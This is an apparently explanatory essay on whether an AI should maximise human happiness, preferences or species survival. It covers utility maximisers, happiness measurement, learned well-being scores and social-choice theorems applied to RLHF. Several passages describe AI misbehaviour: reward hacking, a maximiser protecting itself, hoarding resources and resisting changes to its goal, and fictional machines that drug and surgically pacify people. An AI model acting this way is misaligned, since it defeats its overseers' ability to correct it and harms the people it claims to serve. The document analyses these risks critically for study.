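# Human happiness or species survival as the goal of an AI

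## Three goals an AI could be given for humanity

Human happiness, the satisfaction of human preferences and the survival of the human species are three goals that philosophers, AI researchers and novelists have imagined giving to a very capable artificial intelligence (AI). A government can try to keep its citizens alive and reasonably content while letting them do much of what they want, and progress on one of these usually helps with the others. But a system that pursues a single goal and has the power to reshape the world might drug people to make them happy, or lock them up to keep them safe. Much of the debate is about whether any simple goal avoids such outcomes.

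### Goals, maximisers and proxies

A goal is whatever developers build or train an AI system to bring about. They often write it as what economists and decision theorists call a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. *Happiness*, a section of the AI Safety Book textbook, illustrates this with an incident in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted charger. Alexa had no estimate of what this would do to her. In the textbook's example, a system with a "wellbeing function" might score the outcome at −6 and suggest something else.

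Writing such a function by hand is hard. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so needs a function that assigns each possible world a utility in proportion to the happiness it contains. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. Defining it with another high-level phrase, such as the enjoyment of human potential, leaves the problem unsolved, because the definition must ultimately be written in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Developers can now avoid writing the definition by training a model on examples that people have rated, but the learned score may track only what the raters said about happiness, rather than happiness itself.

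A maximiser is a system that picks whichever available action it expects to score highest on its goal, with no point at which it has done enough. "Expects" has an exact meaning here. For each action *a*, the system multiplies the utility *U* of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An even chance of 100 points or nothing is worth 50 points on average, so a maximiser chooses it over a certain 49. A maximiser gives no weight to anything the function leaves out, so it will give up any amount of that for the smallest gain in points.

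This is very different from how a person cares about something. A mother who cares about her children's happiness also cares about their honesty, her own work and the neighbours. She gets tired, notices when a plan has become absurd, and sometimes thinks the children are happy enough. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that none of this follows from intelligence, if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Their example is a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. Being very good at this gives the machine no reason to be honest, respond to moral argument, or decide that there are enough paperclips.

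A maximiser also has reasons to do things that nobody put in its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), following earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, lists protecting itself, acquiring resources and preserving its own utility function. An agent preserves its utility function because it judges a proposed change to its goal by the goal it has now, and by that standard it will nearly always do worse after the change. It acquires resources because more energy and computing power help with almost any goal, and humans hold some of those resources. So even if a goal is harmless as a wish, that does not tell us much about whether a machine that maximises it would be harmless.

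A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as smiles or ratings in place of happiness. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being* notes that quality-adjusted life years roughly measure how healthy people are, but analysts often use them as an indicator of welfare. This is tolerable in public health because officials can drop a policy if they see it raising the figure while making patients miserable. A maximiser with only the figure to go by has no such reason to stop. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) describes the general pattern, which AI researchers call reward hacking, where an agent finds a formally valid way to collect more reward that its designer never intended. The agent's own scoring counts this as a better result, even though the designer considers it a fault. The paper argues that reward hacking becomes more likely as agents and their tasks grow more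 complex.

### What each goal counts

The happiness goal is to make people's lives feel as good to them as possible. It needs separating from well-being, or welfare, which means how well a life goes for the person living it, whatever that turns out to consist in. Happiness may be all there is to well-being, or it may be one part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sets out the standard division of views:

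- Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham's simple version measures an experience by how intense it is and how long it lasts.
- Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists found this attractive because people's choices reveal their wants, while pleasure sits inside the head and is hard to measure.
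- Objective list theories hold that some things, for example knowledge or friendship, are good for a person for reasons that go beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

A thought experiment by Robert Nozick shows where these views disagree. Imagine a machine that gives its user any experiences she likes for the rest of her life, without her knowing that she is on it. She believes she is writing a great novel. On a simple hedonist view, her life is going very well. A desire theorist can object that she wanted to write a novel but has not written one, and a list theorist can object that she has achieved nothing and knows very little about her own situation. Many readers think the case refutes hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the usual quick dismissal methodologically unsound, noting that hedonists can reply that our distrust of the machine is itself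 a habit of mind that serves pleasure in the long run.

Wireheading is similar to Nozick's machine but cruder. It means producing reward or pleasure directly, by electrode, drug or tampering, without the events that normally cause it. The person feels wonderful without even the illusion of doing something, such as writing a novel.

The preference goal is to bring about what people rank higher rather than what they rank lower. "Satisfaction" is a slightly misleading word for this because it suggests a feeling. Muehlhauser and Helm call a desire objectively satisfied when the desired thing happens, and subjectively satisfied when the person believes it has happened. A system that aims at subjective satisfaction could succeed by deceiving people. The preference goal here uses the objective sense, so it is the counterpart of a desire theory of well-being.

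The survival goal is for the human species to continue to exist, regardless of how people live. It can be scored as the probability that humans still exist at some later date. None of the theories of well-being directly supports this goal, because they are about how well a person's life goes, not whether the species continues. People who want humanity to survive usually have further reasons, such as the good lives their descendants could lead, but the survival goal doesn't include those reasons.

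### Four futures

To compare the goals, suppose an AI can steer the world into one of four futures. Happiness has a maximum score of 10, and 0 means a life that feels neither good nor bad.

| Future | Who lives in it | Happiness of each | Extinction risk per century | Total human happiness | Total happiness of all minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion free people | 7 | 1% | 70 billion | 70 billion |
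| B | 10 billion people under permanent brain stimulation | 10 | 0.1% | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| C | 10,000 people in a guarded enclosure | 4 | 0.001% | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| D | No humans; a trillion digital minds | 9 | Humans already extinct | 0 | 9 trillion |

A digital mind is a hypothetical conscious mind that runs on a computer. The figure of one trillion in future D is invented, like the other figures, but there is a reason to make it large. The AI Safety Book notes that digital minds might need little beyond cheap electricity for power and cooling, so the same resources could support far more digital minds than humans.

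An AI that maximises total human happiness picks future B, and one that maximises human survival picks C. One that maximises the happiness of all minds, human or not, picks D, where total happiness is ninety times that in B. None of the three AIs picks A, though most people alive today would presumably choose it if shown all four futures.

The preference goal might therefore pick A, but only if the AI counts the preferences people have now. People under stimulation in B may well want nothing except for it to continue, so an AI that counts the preferences people will have after it has stimulated them would again rate B very highly.

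With these numbers, the happiness goal still favors B and the survival goal still favors C when we look beyond a single century. If each risk stays fixed and populations stay the same size until extinction, humanity lasts about 100 centuries on average in A, 1,000 in B and 100,000 in C. Multiplying by the happiness in each century gives roughly 7 trillion for A, 100 trillion for B and only 4 billion for C. B's total is about fourteen times A's, up from less than one and a half times in a single century, because B is both happier and safer. C's total over its whole expected history is smaller than A's in a single century.

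The survival score also produces odd results. Over 10,000 years, the chance that humanity avoids extinction is about 37% in A, 90% in B and 99.9% in C. Moving from B to C raises that chance by more than nine percentage points but cuts the population from ten billion to ten thousand. A person who cared a great deal about human survival would still hesitate to make that trade, whereas an AI with only the survival goal would have no reason to. If B and C carried the same risk, the AI would be indifferent between them, since the species continues in both.

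The example compares final outcomes and leaves out how each would come about. This matters most for C and D, which presumably involve either billions of deaths or a very long decline in births. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill or coerce people will object to that process whatever the totals are. The example also stipulates the extinction risks, and a critic could reasonably doubt that ten thousand people in one enclosure are safer than ten billion spread over a planet.

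### From the humanoids to superintelligence

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, is about machines built to make people happy and keep them safe. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds that a new firm nearby is offering humanoids, small black machines that a single great brain controls from the distant planet Wing IV. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey, and to guard men from harm, and one of them assures Underhill that they exist "only to increase the happiness and safety of mankind". They ask people to sign over their property in exchange for service, and begin to take over driving because, they say, it is too dangerous for humans. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) recounts how they stop Underhill's wife from cooking, because kitchens contain sharp tools, and from reading novels,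 because novels are about unhappy people in danger. When someone finds this unbearable, they operate on his brain to remove the wish to rebel. Underhill learns that his lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids after a weapon based on his own discovery had destroyed his world. The two men try to destroy the central brain and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes without his memories and says that he is happy, and Underhill goes home to sit with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

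The humanoids try to keep people safe and happy, and in principle they obey, but protecting people from harm takes priority over what people want. In the sequel, *The Humanoids*, they give those who stay unhappy a drug called Euphoride, which according to the Libertarian Futurist Society (2007) reduces people to the mental state of childhood. Around 2000, the idea of a machine devoted to human happiness moved from fiction into technical proposals. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, for example, Hibbard (2001) proposed that AI systems learn to value human happiness. The best-known discussion of how hard it is to specify such a goal is in Bostrom's 2014 book.

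### A powerful AI and the assistants of today

The four futures assume an AI that can bring about any of them. Muehlhauser and Helm make the same assumption in their example of a "Golem Genie", which will enforce a moral theory of your choice throughout the universe. The genie is immensely powerful and follows instructions literally, without the common sense a human servant would use to fill in what you left unsaid. Whether anyone will build such an AI is a separate question from what it would do.

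*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces the expectation that advanced AI will be a maximiser to a family of mathematical results. These show that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions must act as if it were maximising expected utility. If advanced AI will be rational, and rationality means meeting those conditions, then advanced AI will be a maximiser. But *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) observes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if the utility function may depend on whole histories of action. For example, a system that twitches at random maximises the function that awards a point for exactly those twitches. The theorems therefore cannot show on their own that a system will pursue a simple goal such as human happiness to the exclusion of everything else.

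A more recent paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), argues that imposing a strict utility function on a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, would be a mistake. It would risk the fate of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and it would make the model less creative by ruling out every line of thought that did not directly serve the goal. The paper adds that no agent, however intelligent, could list and remove every possible obstacle to its plans. These are decent reasons for a developer not to build a maximiser, but they are less reassuring about how one would behave. A competent maximiser would allow itself any detour that helped in the end, and it would need to overcome only the obstacles it actually met.

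Developers train today's assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and nobody has asked these systems to choose a future for the species. They raise a different question, whether a system that learns from approval ends up serving its users or merely pleasing them, and researchers can test that on real conversations. The results bear only indirectly on the hypothetical AI. They can show how a proxy for happiness diverges from happiness in practice, but not that a future system will be a maximiser or have the power to choose between A and B.

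## Happiness as something to be measured and added up

The four futures came with happiness scores. An AI choosing between real futures would have to obtain such scores and add them up across people and time. Economists have studied survey answers about happiness for over fifty years, and Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) note in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* that these answers now inform government policy, as in the UK Treasury's Green Book. An AI that maximised happiness would rely entirely on such answers, so it matters a great deal whether a score of 7 means anything precise.

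### Feelings, memories and judgements

Researchers measure several things they call happiness. One is momentary feeling, or how good or bad an experience feels as it happens. The usual method is experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random times of day to report how they feel right then. Of these measures, this comes closest to the happiness goal and to Bentham's hedonism, but it covers only a small part of a life. The AI Safety Book cites an estimate by the psychologist Paul Bloom that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments, if each lasts three seconds. Someone who answers five prompts a day for a week reports on 35 moments out of roughly 134,000. That may be enough for a decent average, but it will usually miss a rare moment of terror or joy.

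Remembered feeling is how good or bad a person later thinks an experience was. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of her life as a whole. A common way to measure it is the Cantril ladder. People imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average life satisfaction. Finland came top in 2023 with 7.8, according to *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024).

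These measures can rank the same two experiences differently. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, apparently because it ended less badly. An AI would therefore add the extra 30 seconds of pain if it maximised remembered feeling, but not if it maximised momentary feeling.

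Life satisfaction can differ from both. A trainee surgeon might answer most prompts with "tired" or "anxious" and still put herself on step 9, because she is becoming what she always wanted to be. An AI with the goal of raising her average momentary happiness might steer her towards an easier job. Most of the large surveys measure satisfaction, so they are relevant to the happiness goal only to the extent that satisfied people also feel good.

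### The trouble with averages

Suppose that a survey offers three answers, and that researchers number them 1, 2 and 3. Two people in one group answer 1 and 3. Two people in another group both answer 2. The groups have the same average. But the numbers are labels that the researchers chose, and the answers themselves establish only an order. Other labels that keep the order give other results:

| Values of the three answers | Average of the group that answered lowest and highest | Average of the group that answered in the middle |
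|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2.8, 3 | 2 | 2.8 |

The first group is happier if the step from the middle answer to the top one is a large step in feeling, and the second group is happier if it is a small one. An AI that could produce either pattern of answers in a population would need to know how large the step is, which it can't determine from the answers alone.

The economists Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this problem affects nearly all comparisons of average happiness between groups. An earlier draft, Bond and Lang (2016), gives an example. In group A, 20% of people say they are "not too happy", 60% "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy". In group B the figures are 19%, 53% and 28%, so B looks happier. Happiness presumably varies smoothly, with each answer covering a range of it, so Bond and Lang assume that it follows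 a bell curve in each group, and they place the boundaries between the three answers at 0 and 1. Group A then has a mean μ of 0.50 and a standard deviation σ of 0.59, while group B has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. B's average is higher, but happiness also varies more within B, and its most miserable people are worse off than A's.

Now relabel the scale so that differences among unhappy people count for more. One way is to replace each level of happiness *X* with −e^(−*cX*), for some positive number *c*. A happier person still gets a higher number, so the order stays the same. The average of a group becomes

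−exp(−*c*μ + ½*c*²σ²)

In this formula, a larger spread σ lowers the average, and this effect grows with *c*. For any *c* above about 1.75, group A has the higher average. The survey answers fit every value of *c* equally well. Bond and Lang prove that such a reversal is always possible when two groups follow the same kind of bell curve with different spreads, and in real data the spreads are almost never identical.

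The empirical appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2018) applies the method to nine well-known findings. One is the Easterlin paradox, that Americans have not become happier on average as the country has grown richer. The spread of reported happiness narrowed as incomes rose, so a scale that stretches the unhappy end turns the slightly negative relation between income and happiness into a positive one. Making the positive relation statistically significant takes a considerably stronger stretch, so the data do not show that growth made Americans happier either. Where the data allowed it, Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the scale in the same way, and rejected this every time. That test still assumes a particular family of curves, but it is natural to worry that two equally happy people may report different numbers.

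An AI that maximises total happiness and can affect how many people exist also needs to know where a neutral life falls on the scale. In the four futures, 0 meant a life that feels neither good nor bad, but the bottom of the Cantril ladder is the worst possible life. If the choice is between ten people on step 6 and five people on step 8, adding up the steps gives 60 against 40, which favours the larger population. But if a neutral life is on step 5, the totals above neutral are 10 and 15, which favours the smaller population. The neutral point doesn't affect comparisons of averages in a fixed population, and surveys rarely include a question about it.

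### Evidence that the answers mean something

Bond and Lang's opponents have good evidence that people don't answer at random, and Bond and Lang do not claim that they do. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people for decades in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health predicted whether they would move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital in the following year. They then compared the predictive power of this single number with that of a set of economic and social facts, such as income, education, marital status and number of children.

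The single satisfaction number predicted better than the economic and social facts in nine of twelve comparisons, though many of the margins were thin. For moving house in Germany, satisfaction explained 0.091 of the variation and the facts explained 0.089. The gap was larger for job changes in the United Kingdom, at 0.044 against 0.020. The facts predicted better for moving house in Australia and for hospital visits in two of the three countries. Still, it is surprising that one made-up number can compete with so many facts. The relation was also fairly close to a straight line, so each extra point of satisfaction went with a roughly similar fall in the chance of leaving. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting.

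Bond and Lang had already answered this kind of evidence in their 2016 draft. Test scores also predict wages and employment, but a ten-point gap at the top of a test need not reflect the same difference in ability as a ten-point gap at the bottom. The straight line shows that steps on the scale are equal steps in feeling only if every equal increase in misery raises the chance of quitting by the same amount, and nobody can check that without already having a measure of misery. Kaiser and Oswald therefore have a strong reply to the claim that the numbers are meaningless, but a weaker one to the objection that they can't be averaged.

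Plant defends averaging more directly. He starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that conversation is cooperative. People who want a listener to understand how they feel have reason to use a scale as the listener expects, with equal steps and shared endpoints. He then reviews evidence that they do. In one study, people rated their own height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and their ratings rose almost exactly in line with their measured height. Another study asked people about their mood twice, a week apart, and found that reports varied by about the same amount at every level. If each point near the top of the scale covered a much wider range of feeling, very happy people's reports would have hardly changed. The inference that the steps are equal assumes that happy and unhappy people's moods vary equally, which seems plausible but is unproven.

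Plant objects that Bond and Lang show what would follow if people used the scale very unevenly, but don't show that anyone does. He thinks the scales are close enough to linear and comparable that few practical conclusions would change. The worst revisions he finds are some changes in the international rankings and a reversal of the finding that men are happier than women.

To measure how unevenly people use a 0 to 10 satisfaction scale, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to move sliders to show how far apart the points had seemed when they answered. They scored unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring points, divided by the largest standard deviation possible, so equal gaps score 0 and a scale on which a single gap covers the whole range scores 1. The average was about 0.17 among people who passed the attention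 and comprehension checks.

By the same formula, the relabellings in the table above score 0.5 and 0.8, so both are much more extreme than ordinary use. But the two groups in that example were tied, and a far smaller relabelling is enough to break a tie. At a score of 0.17, the middle answer could be worth anything from about 1.83 to 2.17, so either group could come out ahead.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. About a quarter change sign under some plausible relabelling, and about 60% do if any order-preserving relabelling is allowed. The findings that unemployment lowers satisfaction and income raises it are fairly robust, but the relative size of the two effects can vary substantially even when people's use of the scale is only mildly uneven.

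I think this is the most important result for an AI with a happiness goal. A government that wants to know whether unemployment is bad for people can rely on the surveys. An AI deciding how many people to leave unemployed so that others can be richer needs the ratio between the two effects, which is less reliable. It would also look for extreme outcomes, but most answers in the German and Australian data fall between 7 and 10, and nobody has checked how well the scale works for lives far better than any the respondents have known.

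### Getting used to things

Even with a perfect scale for happiness, an AI would have to account for people getting used to things. In a 1978 study, the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues compared a small group of lottery winners with people who had not won and with people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the non-winners, and they took less pleasure in everyday things such as talking with a friend. The accident victims were less happy than the non-winners, though still above the middle of the scale. The researchers had no measurements from before the wins and accidents, so the study could not show that people return to a fixed level of happiness whatever happens to them, although many readers took it as evidence of this.

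Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, support a limited version of the idea that people adapt to major events. Plant summarises studies in which people's reported well-being moves back towards its old level in the years after such an event. On average, people adapt fully to getting married and to bereavement, but only partly to becoming disabled or unemployed. The benefit of being in a relationship does not wear off completely either.

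Happiness ratings might recover for another reason. Suppose Sam rates his happiness at 8, has a serious accident, and two years later says 8 again. He may be as happy as before, which is adaptation. Or he may be less happy and have lowered his idea of what a 10 is, which Plant calls rescaling. An AI that relied on Sam's rating would find nothing to fix in either case. Plant favours adaptation because rescaling would presumably affect all life events alike, while ratings recover fully after some and only partly after others. This is suggestive, but an accident may change a person's idea of the best possible life more than a wedding does. Another check is to compare ratings with people's memories. In one dataset Plant discusses, about 6,000 of 75,000 people said their life had got better or worse over the past year while their ratings moved the other way. Faulty memory or rescaling could explain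 the mismatch in this fairly small minority.

Adaptation gives a happiness maximiser a reason to change people rather than their circumstances. Suppose a better house lifts someone's happiness from 7 to 8, and half of the remaining gain wears off each year. Adding up the yearly gains over forty years gives 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or about 2 points. If the AI could instead use a drug or a change to her brain to raise her usual level by half a point for good, the gains over the same forty years would add up to 20 points, ten times as much. Adding up happiness this way also gives some losses little weight. If a widow's score recovers within a few years, her husband's death counts only as a few years of lower scores, however much she would have given to prevent it.

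When people do not fully adapt to better circumstances, the improvement continues to make them happier. A happiness maximiser would therefore have a lasting reason to find people work, for example. But it would still compare the benefit with that of the most effective change it could make to the people themselves.

### Learning a score from people's judgements

Nobody can write down a formula for happiness, so some researchers have trained models to predict how people judge different situations. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues asked online workers to write pairs of short scenarios and say which was more pleasant for the person in them, from the point of view of a typical American. For instance, eating a sour apple is more pleasant than eating a laundry detergent pod. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers threw out those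 with substantial disagreement. This left about 23,000 pairs, roughly 14,000 of them for training.

The model reads one scenario *s* at a time and outputs a single number *U*(*s*). During training, the researchers penalised it by

−log σ(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *s*₁ is the scenario that people preferred. The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that people would prefer the first. Equal scores give 50%, and the penalty shrinks as the preferred scenario's score rises above the other. Guessing would put 50% of pairs in the right order, while the best model managed 81.9% on ordinary test pairs and 67.4% on a harder set from which the researchers had filtered out easy cues.

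The AI Safety Book illustrates the output with a trolley problem. A train is heading for three people, and a lever would send it towards one person on another track. "I pull the lever" scores −4.6 and "I don't pull the lever" scores −7.9. The gap of 3.3 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 96% that people would call pulling the lever the more pleasant scenario. The textbook concludes that pulling the lever increases well-being.

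I don't think the scores support that conclusion. The workers judged how pleasant a scenario was for the person in it, who in these two sentences is most naturally the one at the lever. The scores may reflect how horrible it would be to stand there and do nothing, without counting the people on the tracks. They also leave out who those people are, what they would consent to, and whether killing one person is worse than letting three die. Other outputs of the same model show that it wasn't adding up anyone's welfare. It scored "Everyone on Earth died" above "I got into a severe car accident", winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and a half-full cup above a half-empty one.

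Current language models are far more capable than those of 2020 and would probably avoid the mistake about the prize money, but the training data would still limit them. The workers only ranked the scenarios, so the gap between two scores reflects how confidently the model predicts people's ranking, not how much better one scenario feels. A well-trained model could put a wide gap between winning $101 and winning $100 because almost everyone would prefer $101. This is another form of Bond and Lang's problem. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024) adds that a single number may miss long-term effects and the variety of people's emotional responses.

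Mazeika and colleagues (2022) extended the approach from text to video. According to the AI Safety Book, their model learned to rank clips by pleasantness from a large set of clips and people's emotional responses to them. Video captures far more of how a situation looks and sounds than text does, but this method measures the feelings of viewers, who might be amused by a clip of a stranger falling off a bicycle.

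The more recent Flourishing AI Benchmark (2025) uses language models to grade chatbots' advice on seven dimensions of a good life, including relationships, health, finances and meaning. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when the scores are uneven. With two dimensions, scores of 100 and 4 have an ordinary average of 52 but a geometric mean of 20, so a chatbot cannot make up for neglecting one part of life by excelling at another. The benchmark's idea of well-being is broader than pleasantness, but it still gives an AI no way to score the lives in futures A to D, because it assesses answers and not the lives of the people who receive them.

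The AI Safety Book also suggests a more modest use for a learned well-being function, as an "artificial conscience". The AI keeps its original goal and estimates the value of each action as usual. A separate model predicts the well-being that would result, and if this falls below a threshold, the system subtracts a penalty from the action's value. Such a filter can tolerate many of the errors described above, because it only has to identify which outcomes fall below the threshold. The 2020 model could still get this wrong. If developers had set the threshold between its scores for the car accident and for the death of everyone on Earth, the filter would have penalised the accident but not the extinction.

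## Preferences that differ from person to person

An AI that aims to satisfy people's preferences only has to learn which outcomes they rank higher, which seems easier than measuring happiness. But people rank outcomes differently. If one man wants a quiet street and his neighbour wants a nightclub on it, the AI cannot satisfy both, however well it understands them.

Some writers conclude that no AI could serve everyone's values. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, call the notion of a universally moral AI "ill-defined", because human morality is plural and varies with context and history. Applied to preferences, the argument goes like this:

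1. An AI that satisfies human preferences needs one ranking of outcomes to act on.
2. People supply many rankings, and these conflict.
3. So the AI needs a rule for merging the many rankings into one.
4. Different rules give different results for the same people, and no rule is neutral.
5. So "satisfy human preferences" does not settle what the AI should do.

"Ill-defined" could mean that the goal is incomplete, or that it is meaningless because nothing could count as a good way of filling the gap. If its premises are true, the argument supports the claim that the goal is incomplete, but showing that it is meaningless would require something stronger than the fourth premise.

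### A majority that goes in circles

The obvious rule is to let the majority decide. Suppose three people must choose whether to build an allotment (A), a basketball court (B) or a car park (C) on an empty lot.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. Whatever the AI builds, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. If the AI holds a vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the order decides the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, and starting with B against C leads to A.

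With three voters who each pick a ranking at random, such a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues (2025) that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of people grows. This can't be true for every set of options, since with three options and random rankings the chance stays below 9% however many people vote. It is more plausible when the options are all the answers a chatbot could give, because a cycle among any three of them is enough. Real preferences aren't random, which can make cycles much rarer.

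### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked around 1950 whether some cleverer rule could avoid such trouble. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking and return a ranking for the group, and set out conditions that a reasonable rule should meet:

- It works for any combination of rankings that people might have.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
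- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B, and not on what they think of C.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options. Majority voting fails the consistency condition, as in the empty lot example. A rule that gives points for each place in people's rankings is consistent, but it can change the group's order of A and B when people change their minds only about C.

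Arrow's theorem supports the premise that no rule is neutral, since anyone who picks a rule must decide which condition to give up. However, the theorem covers only rules that use rankings. Such rules have to ignore how strongly people feel, even if voter 1 is desperate for an allotment and voter 2 hardly cares.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Another economist, John Harsanyi, published a more encouraging result in 1955. He let people rank gambles as well as outcomes, which gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. On a scale with C at 0 and A at 1, B is worth 0.8 to her.

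Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of gambles is consistent enough to fit such a scale, that the group's ranking is too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that the group's value for an outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

W(*x*) = *w*₁U₁(*x*) + *w*₂U₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙUₙ(*x*)

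If the group must also prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every person's weight is positive. But the theorem does not determine how large each weight should be.

| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum after doubling Ben's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The sum is higher for X, but doubling Ben's numbers makes it higher for Y. Ben's choices would stay the same, even between gambles, because they depend only on the ratios between his numbers. Doubling his numbers has the same effect as giving him a weight of 2, and Y wins for any weight above 1.25. To pick the weight, the AI needs to know whether Ben wants Y more than Ann wants X. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility.

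One way around this is to set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Suppose Ben values Y at 0.8 because he would prefer Z, which is unavailable. If his scale covers only the available options, Y rises to 1 and ties with X. The choice between X and Y therefore depends on whether the AI includes unavailable options in the scale. This method also gives a person's faint preference the same weight as the preference of someone whose life is at stake.

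Harsanyi thought that people can compare utilities by imagining themselves in someone else's position, and they do this all the time. A father with one child who has broken an arm and another who has lost a toy knows which to deal with first, and any sensible weights would put the broken arm first too. It's harder to say how many lost toys would be as bad as one broken arm, and a maximiser would need an exact number. The economist Amartya Sen objected that numbers based on gambles may partly reflect people's taste for risk, so a cautious person and a bold one could get different numbers for outcomes that matter equally to them.

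Harsanyi's sum also assumes a fixed set of people. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that worse problems arise when a system's decisions affect who will exist. He relies on a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius rather than on Arrow's theorem, partly because an AI might be able to compare people's preferences. Arrhenius's theorem shows that every complete ranking of possible populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. One is that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than any population of very happy people.

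Eckersley adds that learning the ranking from human choices would not help, because the result would still be a ranking. He suggests that the AI should instead express uncertainty by assigning a probability to the claim that one outcome is better than another. If *n* principles together force a cycle, at least one of them must then have a chance of 1/*n* or more of being violated. In the empty lot example, if the AI picks one of the three voters at random and adopts her ranking, it has a one in three chance of going against any given majority preference. For a cycle of three, no method can get the highest of these chances below one in three.

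### The voting rule inside chatbot training

Developers already merge people's preferences when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually train the reward model with the same formula that Hendrycks and colleagues used for pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, which assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same underlying scores.

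When raters disagree, training an AI on their comparisons of answers applies a voting rule, even if no one intended it to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that, with enough data, this training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the alternatives.

Suppose five raters see answers P, Q and R, where R is a slightly clumsier rewording of Q. From best to worst, three rank them P, Q, R and two rank them Q, R, P.

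| Answer | Wins against P | Wins against Q | Wins against R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| R | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Q ranks first, although most raters prefer P. Without R, P would beat Q by 60% to 40%. Arrow's theorem would lead one to expect this failure of independence, which matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies, though developers then have to decide what counts as a near-copy.

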